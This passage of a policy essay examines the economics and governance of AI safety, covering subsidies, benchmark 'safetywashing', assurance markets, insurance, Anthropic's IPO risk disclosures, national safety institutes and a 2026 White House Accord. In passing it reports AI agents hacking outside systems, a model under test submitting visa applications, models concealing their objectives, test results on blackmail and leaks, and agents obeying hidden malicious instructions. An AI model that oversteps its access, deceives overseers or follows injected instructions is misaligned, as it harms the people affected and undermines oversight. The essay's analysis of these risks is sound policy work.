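The real offset could be smaller. A lab that uses 25% of its computing power for safety and 75% for capability research has none left to serve customers. The labs in the model accept this because they earn nothing from customers during the race, but real AI companies need the revenue. Gan also imposes the 25% share on every lab, whereas a tax credit would have to lead every lab to multiply its safety share by five.

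No government is likely to come close to the common rule's results. To reach 5.8%, the labs reduce capability research to 0.06% of their computing power and take 69 months. If the rule can delay them by at most a year, the chance of catastrophe is 47%, only modestly below the 53.6% from increasing the safety share without slowing down. The comparison between 53.6% and 4.1% shows how much pacing could achieve in the model, but 47% is a fairer guide to the effect of a limited delay.

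The value of slowing AI development also depends on safety research. If safety researchers learned nothing over time, a slower race would only expose the world to dangerous models for longer, and even the common rule wouldn't slow the labs down. Incentives that pay for good safety research therefore help make a speed limit worthwhile.

A single lab that adopts the slow pace of the common rule achieves only about 27% of the risk reduction that the rule achieves when it binds everyone. Its two rivals reduce their capability research only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. The September 2026 White House accord would not slow the race in Gan's model, because it leaves each lab free to choose its own speed.

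### When capability gains count as safety

Both models assume that everyone can tell safety spending from performance spending. In practice, a government that pays for safety may get ordinary capability research under a different name. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) studied this problem in *Safetywashing* by comparing dozens of language models. They combined each model's results on standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics into a single capability score, then measured how closely safety benchmark results correlated with it.

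Scores on many safety benchmarks correlated closely with models' general capabilities. The correlation was 82.2% for ETHICS, a test of everyday moral knowledge, 81.2% for TruthfulQA, which checks whether models repeat common misconceptions, and 78.7% for MT-Bench, which rates conversations. The correlation between the mathematics sections of the SAT and ACT, two American university entrance exams, is similar, at 81.5%. A developer could improve its results on these benchmarks just by training a larger model.

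On other benchmarks, more capable models tended to get worse safety scores. The correlation between capability and safety score was −66.8% for resisting sycophancy, the tendency to repeat the user's preferred answer back, and −49.9% for MACHIAVELLI, which tests for power-seeking and harmful behaviour in text-based adventure games. On measures like these, a developer can't pass off a larger model as safety progress. Ren and colleagues suggest that benchmarks of what a model knows about ethics may correlate with capability more than benchmarks of how it tends to behave do, but they warn against relying on that distinction without checking the data.

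The problem persists in newer models. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. Benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with other benchmarks meant to measure the same kind of safety. For privacy and unsafe behaviour, the correlations with capability were negative, so more capable models tended to do worse. The findings held for models released before and after October 2024.

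Desai and colleagues give the example of BBQ, a common test of bias. The model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym together, and has to say which of them is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to know. A sexist model might choose John, but so might a model that reasons badly, so better reasoning alone raises the score. The researchers found that BBQ accuracy followed reasoning benchmarks more closely than other bias benchmarks, yet it is often the only bias result companies report when they release a model.

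*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports that tests of AI agents have different flaws. In one test, R-Judge, a model must decide whether records of agents' actions are unsafe, and 52.7% of them are. A program that always answered "unsafe" would score 0.690 on the benchmark's main measure, higher than five of the 21 models tested. That measure gives no direct credit for recognising a safe record. On another measure, which gives safe and unsafe records equal weight, the program would do no better than chance.

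Wang and colleagues also used AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, so a model that tries to help a criminal and fails can score as well as one that refuses. Llama-3.1-8B, one of the least capable of the 18 models they compared, had the best safety score. In a separate test that used fictional scenarios, more capable models were worse at refraining from blackmail and leaks. The sample is small, and the researchers ran each model only once per benchmark. However, *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), a review of 40 benchmarks, also describes preliminary evidence from several sources that more capable agents are easier to attack or more likely to misbehave.

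These correlations give a rough idea of *θ*, the size of the safety tax. Some kinds of safety seem to improve with capability, and others seem to get worse. The subsidy is needed more for the second kind, since the first kind largely improves as developers make their models more capable. But the correlations also reflect how much each developer spent on safety, so they don't measure *θ* directly.

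### Arbel's answer to relabelling

Arbel says the most serious objection to research subsidies is that safety research is hard to tell from capability research. He thinks it would be irrational for labs to relabel capability research as safety research, because they already have enough incentive to invest in capability and exposure would damage their reputations. He and Eyal-Cohen also propose independent checks and audits.

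This is a good answer to the worry that the subsidy would speed up capability research, but a lab can relabel its work without diverting anything. Suppose a lab already plans to spend $400 million on making its model reason better, and the work will also improve some safety scores. If the lab classifies a quarter of the project as safety research, it receives $25 million of taxpayers' money from a 25% credit without changing the research or reducing the risk.

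In an earlier draft, *Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future*, Arbel (2025) proposed using the tax authority's experience in judging research claims, detailed documentation, and the industry's emerging benchmarks. Documentation can show that a lab did the research, but many of the benchmarks needed to show whether it worked have the flaws that Desai, Wang and their colleagues found.

The rival tax credit proposed by Americans for Responsible Innovation covers eight broad areas, including AI governance and protection against attacks. It requires a company to spend more than it did the year before, but this wouldn't stop companies from relabelling other work as safety, because the relabelled work would look like new spending. The requirement to publish findings is more useful, because a lab that wanted to keep a valuable capability technique secret would have to give up the credit, although the proposal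 allows companies to withhold details for security reasons.

A government could also compare each model with others of similar capability. If models of a certain capability usually score 80 on a safety test and a new one scores 88, the extra 8 points are better evidence of safety work than the total score. The test would still have to measure something that matters, and relying on a single measure could distort what developers do. Desai and colleagues found that models that were better at refusing harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. A bonus based only on refusals would reward a model that refused everything, so it has to take both measures into account.

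Arbel is right that better measurement is a reason to pay for safety research. A tax credit for developing safety tests would be a sensible first step because it doesn't depend on existing tests being good. Credits for higher safety scores could follow once the tests improve.

### Systems that could replace dangerous AI

The best argument for the climate comparison is that some safety technologies are separate products that could replace dangerous systems for some tasks or protect people from them. Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, use low-emission energy as their model for managing risks from AI and synthetic biology. They propose speeding up the development of safety features, defences, and substitutes for the dangerous technology. Much of climate policy's success came from substitutes, whereas most proposals to subsidise AI safety focus on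 safety features.

Specialised AI systems are one possible substitute for dangerous AI. A drug company that needs to predict a protein's shape can use Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which was built for that job and can't write malware or run a company's computers. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has proposed a more general substitute called "Scientist AI", which would explain and predict events without pursuing goals of its own. If such a system could do most of the valuable scientific work, companies and governments would have less reason to build autonomous agents for research. Subsidies could then pay for early versions until they were good enough to compete, as subsidies did for solar power.

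The main obstacle to displacement is that many customers want AI that acts. A system that only answers questions can replace an agent when a doctor wants a second opinion, but not when a company wants AI to find and fix software bugs overnight and test the fixes. The elasticity of substitution will therefore differ between tasks. Customers might also turn a question-answering system into an agent by connecting it to software that carries out its suggestions. A specialised biology model may pose no risk of loss of control and still be useful for making a weapon.

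Self-driving cars are a more encouraging case, though safety there is a feature of the product rather than a safer substitute for it. Jensen and colleagues note that few people would buy an unsafe one, so safety is part of what makes the product perform well. In such markets *θ* could be zero or even negative, and cheaper computing power would then make the product safer. The comparison is weaker for frontier models, because the buyer of an unsafe car is likely to be in the crash, while the victims of a biological attack may never have used the model that made it possible.

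Defensive technology can reduce risk without displacing dangerous AI. Sandberg's *Differential Technology Development* gives an early example from the Mohists, a school of thought in ancient China. They spread knowledge of how to defend cities, hoping to make wars of aggression impractical. A modern equivalent is screening orders for synthetic DNA, which makes it harder to build a pathogen, whichever AI model supplied the instructions. AI that finds and repairs software flaws could likewise make cyberattacks harder.

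Unlike safeguards inside a model, tools such as DNA screening and software that finds security flaws can protect people from developers who refuse subsidies and ignore rules. They also fit the competitiveness frame because a country can export them. But a tool that finds software flaws for a defender can also find them for an attacker, so the benefit depends on whether defenders get it first and how quickly they can fix the flaws. DNA screening also doesn't help against an AI system that escapes its developer's control by means that don't involve DNA.

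The idea behind these proposals has always included restricting dangerous technologies. Nielsen (2024) traces the term "differential technological development" to a 2002 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and describes it as accelerating technologies that improve safety while reducing the development of dangerous ones. Sandbrink and colleagues also include delaying or halting risky technologies. A defence is most useful if it arrives before the threat. If a subsidy brings a defensive tool forward from five years away to three, but competition brings the dangerous capability forward from four years to two, the defence still arrives a year too late. If the capability stayed four years away, the defence would arrive a year before it.

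## Whether buyers and investors reward AI safety

Customers pay for some AI safety themselves, so governments don't need to subsidise that part. A bank wants an AI agent that calculates correctly, keeps account data private and follows instructions, because the bank loses money when the agent fails. Other safeguards mostly protect people who have no part in the sale, by stopping strangers from using the same model to design a weapon or stopping the model from escaping its developer's control.

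Suppose a more reliable agent would save each of a developer's 1,000 business customers $2 million a year. The developer could charge up to $2 billion a year for the improvement. Now suppose a separate safeguard halves the yearly chance that the model contributes to a $1 trillion disaster, from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000. That prevents $50 million of expected harm a year, so the safeguard is worth building at a cost of $20 million. But if each customer would suffer one ten-thousandth of the damage, the safeguard is worth only $5,000 a year to each customer and $5 million to all of them together. The developer would find even that hard to collect, because a customer gets the same protection if it leaves the others to pay.

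Some safety work protects both buyers and other people. Training a bank's agent to ignore hidden instructions in an email protects the bank's money and makes it harder for a criminal to use the agent against someone else. Obedience has mixed effects, because an agent that follows instructions closely is less likely to act on its own but more useful to a customer who wants to do harm.

The independent testing Nguyen recommends would help a bank judge a model's reliability, and the bank might pay more for a reliable model. But even if the bank knew exactly how dangerous a model was to strangers, it would still have only $5,000 at stake.

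### Four kinds of customer

Demand for safety varies by type of customer. *Who Will Make Money on AI?*, a May 2026 study by the Washington national security think tank CNAS, compares businesses, consumers, governments and AI companies that use their own models. The study draws on published research and dozens of confidential interviews, so it describes incentives but doesn't measure purchases.

Businesses tend to be cautious, especially in regulated industries. A power company whose AI system cuts off supply could face lawsuits and angry regulators. Industry insiders expect businesses to become the largest source of AI revenue, and CNAS thinks this could start a race to the top in reliability. Most of Anthropic's revenue already comes from businesses, and OpenAI expects about 40% of its revenue to come from them by 2030. Part of businesses' caution comes from regulation and liability, so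 a government that weakened both to help its AI industry would also weaken the demand for safety.

Even a cautious business may struggle to find a safe product. Developers usually publish a "model card" describing each new model and its tests, but the cards follow no common format, and their main readers are other developers. According to CNAS, a company comparing two products may therefore buy something riskier than it wanted, or buy nothing. At the time of the study, only 18% of American businesses used AI for any business function.

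Consumers ask for less safety. They may worry that a hacker will steal their data, but not that their chatbot makes hospitals or power grids easier to attack. Companies that sell to consumers also make money by attracting as many users as possible and holding their attention, so they have little reason to advertise the risks.

Governments should be the best customers for protection against catastrophes because they are responsible for everyone a disaster would hurt. CNAS expects military buyers in particular not to tolerate unpredictable systems, but warns that governments may also press developers to remove safeguards. In February 2026, President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to allow mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Department of War labelled the company a supply-chain risk, according to *Anthropic’s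 S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). A district court ruled in August that the government had retaliated unlawfully, but an appeals panel upheld the label in September.

British defence and security bodies want AI systems tested partly because errors can kill people and partly because they need to check suppliers' claims. Karner, Knack and colleagues (2026), in *Growing the UK’s AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security*, drew this conclusion from 15 interviews with officials and companies. But enthusiasm was uneven, and one interviewee said that people in defence saw assurance as "standing still and thinking about the problem" and valued it less than delivery.

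When a developer uses a model only for its own research, no customer can ask for better safeguards or switch to another supplier. CNAS warns that companies may protect such models less because they assume outsiders will never use them. Keeping a model inside the company reduces misuse, because fewer people have access to it, but a model can escape control without any outside user. CNAS therefore wants to require companies to tell the government about the most severe risks from their internal models.

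### What Britain's assurance figures count

Britain has tried to build an industry on the demand for trustworthy AI. *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), a report by the government's technology department, DSIT, counted 524 firms selling AI assurance in the UK. They employed about 12,600 people and contributed £1.01 billion to the economy. Only 84 of them specialised in assurance, and those accounted for £0.36 billion of that. The largest group was the 225 firms that also develop AI.

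Frontier Economics, the consultancy that made the estimate for the department, also projected in *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK's AI assurance market* that the market would reach £6.53 billion by 2035. The projection assumes that growth continues at about the rate of the previous five years, or about 18% a year.

In September 2025 the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) gave a much higher figure of £18.8 billion, also for 2035, which would take growth of about 30% a year. It didn't show the calculation. Ministers told the UK Parliament that the market "could be worth as much as" this if the country overcame the barriers to adopting AI, so the figure is closer to a best case than a forecast. (The Social Market Foundation, a think tank, had published a similar figure of over £18 billion a year by 2030. But that one measured revenue, and it assumed that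 British firms would win about a twelfth of a $276 billion global market.)

The £18.8 billion target depends on more organisations using AI, whether or not AI becomes safer. DSIT calls assurance a "derivative product" because its sales rise with the use of AI. The market could therefore hit its target while the total risk from AI grew.

### What auditors check and who pays them

Auditors mostly check what their clients care about. For *Ensuring Trustworthy AI* (2024), the DRCF, a group of British regulators, interviewed companies that sell assurance. These companies assess accuracy, data quality, bias and the client's procedures for managing risk. Many said that clients come to them mainly to protect their own reputations, though foreign laws such as the EU AI Act were becoming a more important reason. In DSIT's survey of industry, 98% of respondents were familiar with risk assessments but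 only 35% with red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. Red teaming is one of the main ways to find out whether a model would help someone make a weapon.

Frontier Economics says the market is smaller than it could be partly because of positive externalities. A client pays for the whole audit, while other people receive part of the benefit. Quality is another problem. The roadmap cites a finding by the World Privacy Forum, a research group, that up to 38% of AI governance tools may use measures that could cause harm.

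The company under audit also usually chooses and pays the auditor. An auditor that fails a client may lose it to a more lenient competitor. The client can also limit what the auditor sees. The companies DRCF interviewed said access was often difficult, sometimes because clients cared more about getting a product to market.

Some of the best evidence on this conflict comes from pollution control. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. The economist Esther Duflo and three colleagues ran an experiment in which some factories were instead randomly assigned an auditor, who was paid a fixed fee from a central fund and knew that someone else would recheck some of the readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and their factories cut pollution. The experiment changed several things at once,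 so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from changing how auditors were paid. The law also already limited pollution, so an honest reading could get a factory into trouble.

A similar fund could pay for AI audits, but Britain's roadmap focuses on other problems. It promises a voluntary code of ethics, a framework of the skills auditors need, work on their access to information and £11 million for new testing methods. More skilled auditors would be useful, but they would still depend on their clients for income. Some companies DRCF interviewed warned that standards without enforceable rules could turn assurance into a box-ticking exercise.

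Certification may not spread without help either. Computer Weekly's *Ada Lovelace use market forces to professionalise AI assurance* reports that the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, has suggested funding or subsidies to encourage it. Arbel's tax credit for users of certified systems follows the same reasoning.

### Seat belts before and after the law

Volvo is often cited as a company that profited from safety, but Ford tried to sell safety first, with a "Lifeguard" package for its 1956 cars. Stronger door latches and a steering wheel designed to reduce chest injuries were standard, while lap belts and a padded dashboard cost extra. Accounts of the share of buyers who ordered the belts range from about 2% to about 14%. Chevrolet outsold Ford that year, and many people in the industry concluded that safety didn't sell. The sales figures don't show that the campaign put buyers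 off, because Chevrolet had also outsold Ford in 1955 and American car production fell by about a quarter in 1956.

In 1959 Volvo began fitting a three-point belt, designed by its engineer Nils Bohlin, to the front seats of cars in its home market. Volvo let other carmakers use the patent for free, and the design eventually became standard around the world. Anthropic hopes for a similar result from publishing its safety techniques.

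However, carmakers installed seat belts in large part because of laws. American carmakers made front lap belts standard for the 1964 model year, after several states had started to require them, and a federal rule required belts in new cars from 1968. Most people still did not wear them until later laws required drivers to do so.

| Country | Law on wearing belts | Front-seat use before | Front-seat use after |
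|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 1975 | About a third | About four fifths |
| Britain | 1983 | About 40% | Over 90% |
| United States | State laws from 1984 | 14% in 1983 | 42% in 1987, about 91% now |

Publicity and stricter enforcement also contributed to the American rise, which took decades. But the increases in Sweden and Britain came within months of the laws. Swedes had been able to buy Volvos with three-point belts for more than 15 years by then.

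As with self-driving cars, the buyer gets most of the benefit of a seat belt. Buyers responded to safety once they could compare cars. The US government has published crash-test results since 1979, and carmakers have redesigned cars to score better. In Europe, the testing programme Euro NCAP long rated protection for occupants and pedestrians separately. By the mid-2000s, many new cars earned four or five stars out of five for occupants, but often only one or two out of four for pedestrians. Well-designed ratings for AI systems could similarly lead developers to improve reliability much faster than protection for outsiders.

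### Insurers are leaving the risk out

Insurance could give companies a financial reason to avoid harming outsiders. If a developer or its customer were liable for such harm, an insurer would charge less to cover a safer system, and the discount would reward the developer for building it.

Some major insurers have begun to exclude AI from their general liability policies because they can't work out how large the risks are. CNAS reported this in May, before the worst of the year's incidents had become public, so the exclusions weren't a reaction to them. An exclusion may make customers more cautious about using AI at all, but it gives a careful developer no discount over a careless one. A few companies sell policies specifically for AI, though CNAS considers that market underdeveloped.

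According to Nolan, Anthropic has told investors that no single insurer, and perhaps not even the whole insurance industry, could cover a catastrophic AI incident.

### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic warned investors about the risks of AI in the prospectus for its initial public offering (IPO), filed on 26 October 2026. Its risk section is 69,800 words long, compared with 15,600 in Meta's prospectus, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026). Anthropic said that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that its own models might operate outside its control. Those models now write much of its code and do some of its safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine work to make later models safe. Anthropic also said that some models had become better at concealing their objectives, which could make their alignment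 harder to measure.

These statements are unusually frank, but American law requires companies to tell investors about significant risks, and shareholders may sue a company that leaves one out. The length of the section is therefore weak evidence of how carefully Anthropic behaves. The prospectus also presents harm to the public mainly as a threat to the business. For example, Anthropic warned that its models could develop too quickly for adequate safety measures, which could lead to "safety incidents, regulatory intervention, or reputational harm" (quoted in Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the filing contains little about the risks to everyone else and wants a second prospectus for the public.

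Anthropic also listed a serious incident involving any company's frontier AI as a risk to its own business. If one developer's accident damages them all, each has a reason to want its rivals to be careful. But a careful developer loses part of the reward for its caution, because customers and regulators may blame the whole industry for a rival's accident.

As AI companies become more valuable, their investors have more to lose from ruin, but probably also more to lose from delay. The $50 billion company in the earlier example released its model because its expected loss was $50 million, less than the $200 million cost of waiting. In an earlier leaked version of the prospectus, Anthropic set out a path to a valuation of more than $2 trillion. At $2 trillion, the same one-in-a-thousand chance of ruin is an expected loss of $2 billion, so shareholders should prefer to wait if waiting still costs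 $200 million. But the cost of waiting would probably also be 40 times as high, or $8 billion, and shareholders would again prefer to release the model.

### Did anyone's conduct change?

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had hacked outside systems. If buyers and investors punish unsafe AI, the companies should have lost money or customers as a result.

Investors were still interested in OpenAI in late September. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. As the story broke, OpenAI was reportedly trying to raise at least $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. This doesn't show that investors accepted those terms, and OpenAI might have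 asked for a higher valuation without the incidents, but a company that investors had abandoned would be unlikely to seek such terms.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would delay its IPO until it could "make confident safety decisions". He may have meant that public shareholders would make safety harder by pushing for faster releases. He may also have wanted to fix the company's problems before exposing it to more scrutiny. The delay is a change in conduct, but it affects share sales rather than model releases. Private funding would also make it much easier to wait. On the day his statement was reported, OpenAI announced products designed to make AI more capable and independent, including a new personal assistant.

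The federal government, both a customer and a potential regulator, responded to the incidents with the voluntary White House accord. Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". He had launched an AI-powered website for federal services that morning, so the government was expanding its use of AI despite the incidents. At the signing, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said "safety is how trust is earned".

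There is less evidence about private customers. Anthropic warned investors that its dispute with the Pentagon could lead customers to delay purchases, cancel them or demand stronger contracts. This is a forecast, and the dispute was over safeguards that Anthropic kept, so any customers it lost would have left because of its caution.

Anthropic had made a more costly safety decision in April, before the autumn's disclosures. It withheld its Mythos model from public release, announcing that the model had found a dangerous number of previously unknown software flaws. The company gave up sales, at least for a time, largely to protect people who weren't its customers. CNAS notes that such safeguards remain voluntary. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which lets its directors weigh a public mission against profit, so they could make the same choice after the IPO. But they would have to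 defend it to shareholders who had bought into a company with a path to $2 trillion.

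## What changed when governments tied AI safety to growth

Governments can ask their AI safety officials to help the economy grow. Britain and the United States renamed their AI safety institutes in 2025, and in 2026 the EU delayed part of its AI law to make its companies more competitive. All three talked about growth in similar terms, but their safety officials now have very different budgets and powers.

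### Britain's new name and bigger budget

Britain founded the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to test advanced models and study their risks. It grew out of a taskforce with £100 million of public money. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute and presented the change as part of the government's plan for growth. According to Kraus, the institute said it would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech", although it had pledged in 2023 to study bias and misinformation.

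Most of its other work continued. Kyle added a team on criminal uses of AI, and in July 2025 the institute launched a fund for research on alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. Alignment research has more to do with loss of control than with crime. The institute's technical staff grew from about 30 in May 2024 to more than 100 by 2025. Before the name change, it had published tests of individual models from Anthropic and OpenAI. In December 2025 it published a report on trends across more than 30 models.

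Its budget is about eight times that of its American counterpart, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). That is roughly £60 million a year. In October 2026 the government promised another £120 million. If that money has to last three years, it will raise the annual budget by about two thirds.

HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) justifies spending on security partly by its benefits for growth. It argues that the country will get the economic benefits of AI only if its infrastructure and businesses can withstand attacks, and that the package "gives investors and innovators confidence to build here". The security measures total £415 million, including £100 million for a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats. Britain therefore increased funding for safety work while also promoting growth.

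The package also brings the government closer to the companies whose models it tests. OpenAI and Anthropic will support the new laboratory with up to £200 million in credits for using their models, twice what the government is spending on it. The AI Security Institute isn't funded by those credits, but ministers who depend on a company's gift may be slower to criticise that company.

Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that the institute tests the most powerful models before release. It can do this only because developers let it, since no law allows it to demand access to a model or delay a launch. In the earlier example of a model that gave a novice usable help with a pathogen, the institute might have found the problem, but the head of sales could still have released the model.

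### America's three names in three years

The American AI Safety Institute also dates from November 2023. It was part of the Commerce Department, wrote voluntary guidelines, and agreed with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024 to test their models before release. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It would still test for cyber, biological and chemical risks, but Lutnick also told it to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". This is close to a dual mandate, although it came from an announcement rather than a law.

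In September 2025 the center published a report comparing American models with those of the Chinese company DeepSeek. AI agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as agents built on the American models to follow malicious instructions hidden in their tasks. This finding is useful for safety, and it also suited a government that wanted to sell American AI. Lutnick presented the report as proof of American dominance. A center with this mandate has less reason to publish an equally damaging test of an American model.

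By August 2026 members of Congress were asking why the center had stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed. ABC News doesn't give a reason. The center may have stopped for reasons unrelated to protecting American companies, but outsiders can no longer check whether that is true.

The center receives $10 million a year, about what Congress provided for the original institute in 2024. It has also struggled to keep a leader. The government hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months. The head of the center's parent agency then took over as acting director (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). The center has since changed its name to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) because President Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial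 intelligence".

The center may also be losing its independence. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) describes a report that three senior officials would move to the White House and answer to Michael Kratsios and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. Kratsios is the adviser who approvingly recalled the move "from safety to opportunity". Critics told the Associated Press, which wrote the ABC News article, that officials might alter or mute the center's findings to please the industry. Others thought working closer to the president could bring it more influence and money.

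Being close to political leaders doesn't have to weaken a safety body. In September, Britain appointed Jade Leung as both vice-chair of its AI Security Institute and security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Someone with both jobs can take a worrying test result straight to the people who can act on it. The danger that political closeness will weaken the body is greater when the public can't see the result.

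The center has no power to stop a release either. An executive order of June 2026 invited companies to give national security agencies early access to the models most capable of hacking. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) says the arrangement doesn't let the government approve or block a launch.

### The EU delayed some rules and gained powers over others

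The EU's AI Act was already law when European leaders began to worry more about competitiveness. It requires providers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets a loan, to manage risks, keep records and arrange human oversight. These duties were due to start in August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, which the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to simplify the EU's digital rules, postponed them to December 2027. For AI built into products that have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, it moved the date from August 2027 to August 2028.

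The Commission argued that companies couldn't prepare properly because the technical standards weren't ready. This was a real problem, since the European standards bodies were running late. But the delay leaves job applicants and borrowers without the new protections for another 16 months and gives industry time to ask for further changes.

The Omnibus didn't delay the Commission's powers over general-purpose models, which began on 2 August 2026. The Commission can now demand information from a developer, evaluate its model, and order the developer to reduce a serious risk or take the model off the European market. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

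A developer with $10 billion in revenue could therefore owe $300 million. In the earlier example, the company gained $150 million by releasing its unsafe model instead of waiting. It would wait if it thought a $300 million fine was more likely than not. An order to withdraw the model could cost it much more.

The EU has the strongest legal powers of the three, but the Commission's AI Office, which uses them, also promotes AI. The office opened in 2024 with about €46 million and had more than 125 staff by 2025, but their work also includes funding research and encouraging businesses to adopt the technology.

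| | Britain | United States | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | About £60 million a year, plus £120 million announced in October 2026 | $10 million a year | About €46 million at the start |
| Staff | More than 100 technical staff in 2025 | No permanent director since July 2026 | More than 125 in 2025, including those who promote AI |
| Published tests | Report covering more than 30 models in December 2025 | Stopped publishing by August 2026 | Power to evaluate models since August 2026 |
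| Power to stop a release | None | None | Can restrict or withdraw a model |

### What growth can and can't explain

The competitiveness frame can explain some of these changes. The American center's duty to resist foreign regulation makes no sense as a safety measure, and the Commission defended the Omnibus as a way to make European companies more competitive. But the frame can't explain why Britain's institute grew while America's stopped publishing, since both governments wanted safety work to support growth.

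Governments changed in the same period. Britain elected a Labour government in July 2024, Trump returned to office in January 2025, and Andy Burnham became Britain's prime minister in 2026. Kraus thinks Trump's influence was a major reason democracies paid less attention to AI safety, but he points out that France had already turned against rules for general-purpose models in 2023. He also cites rivalry with China, industry lobbying and growing evidence that AI was useful and profitable.

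Some American Republicans also objected to AI safety for a reason unrelated to competition. They suspected the term was a euphemism for left-wing policies on race, gender and misinformation. That suspicion may explain better than economics why officials dropped those subjects but kept tests for weapons and hacking.

The models changed along with the framing. Britain announced its extra £120 million after a summer in which AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into outside systems, and a government that never mentioned growth might have spent the same money. Separating the effect of the growth framing from that of the incidents would require a similar country that saw the same incidents but kept the old safety language, and there isn't an obvious one.

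Still, the competitiveness frame may weaken protections for individuals more than work on catastrophic risks, perhaps because officials can call catastrophes a security problem. Britain and the United States dropped work on bias, and the EU delayed rules meant largely to protect people from unfair or careless decisions. All three kept some work on catastrophic risks, at least on paper.

The legal basis of the safety work also mattered. The British and American governments could rename an institute and change its priorities with an announcement. The European Commission had to persuade the European Parliament and the member states to amend a law before it could postpone the high-risk duties, and the powers over general-purpose models survived. These three cases fit the critics' argument that a mandate matters more than the words used to promote it, but they are too few to prove that statutes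 protect safety from a change in political mood.

Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the House Science Committee approved Obernolte's bill to write the center into law and authorise its funding. That would make the center harder to abolish, but a secure budget wouldn't give it power over a launch.

### The White House Accord

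The federal government's main response to this year's incidents was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and leaders of six companies signed on 29 September 2026. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, now part of SpaceX, agreed that companies training and deploying frontier models should have four layers of controls and audits. Mascellino describes them as follows:

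1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should ensure that models don't hack or enter other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator also assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board oversees the work, receives reports from the other layers and makes sure the company fixes the problems they find.

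Banks use a similar arrangement, in which one team manages risks, others check its work, and the directors can't easily claim ignorance. It could help at an AI company too. If the safety director in the example couldn't persuade the head of sales to wait, the board committee would at least hear about the failed pathogen test. But the head of sales could argue that a filter on the riskiest questions fixed the problem, and the Accord doesn't define how well the filter must work.

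The Accord has no penalties, creates no new regulatory requirements and lets the companies develop models as fast as they like, so it wouldn't slow the race in Gan's model. An AI company that ignores it risks embarrassment and perhaps the president's anger, but nothing like the loss of licence a bank can face for ignoring its auditors.

The signatories disagreed about what they had signed. Trump called it "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. Basu reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks, who didn't sign it, credited the president with getting companies to accept responsibility for safety. The text commits the companies to act now but says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, so supporters of regulation can treat it as a first draft and opponents can treat it as a reason to wait.

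### What the companies have done since

The Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force, is supposed to follow up. It took its first action after an Anthropic model under test submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman quoted in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). Its leaders then warned AI companies not to report problems late or leave them half fixed, and said that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", but they didn't announce a penalty.

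*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force adopted its charter on 15 October. It has 120 days, or until about 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. It is building a system for companies to report breaches and other incidents, and it has asked the president's science advisers for a report on cyber, biological and control risks. It didn't discuss new laws or rules at its first meeting. In early November, the Associated Press noted that the administration still hadn't said how it would monitor the Accord.

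On 3 December, the companies agreed to deadlines. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, each will form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. Each will have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January. The promise about directors is weaker, since each company only "will aim to have" its independent board committee meet by 31 January, according to the White House wording quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

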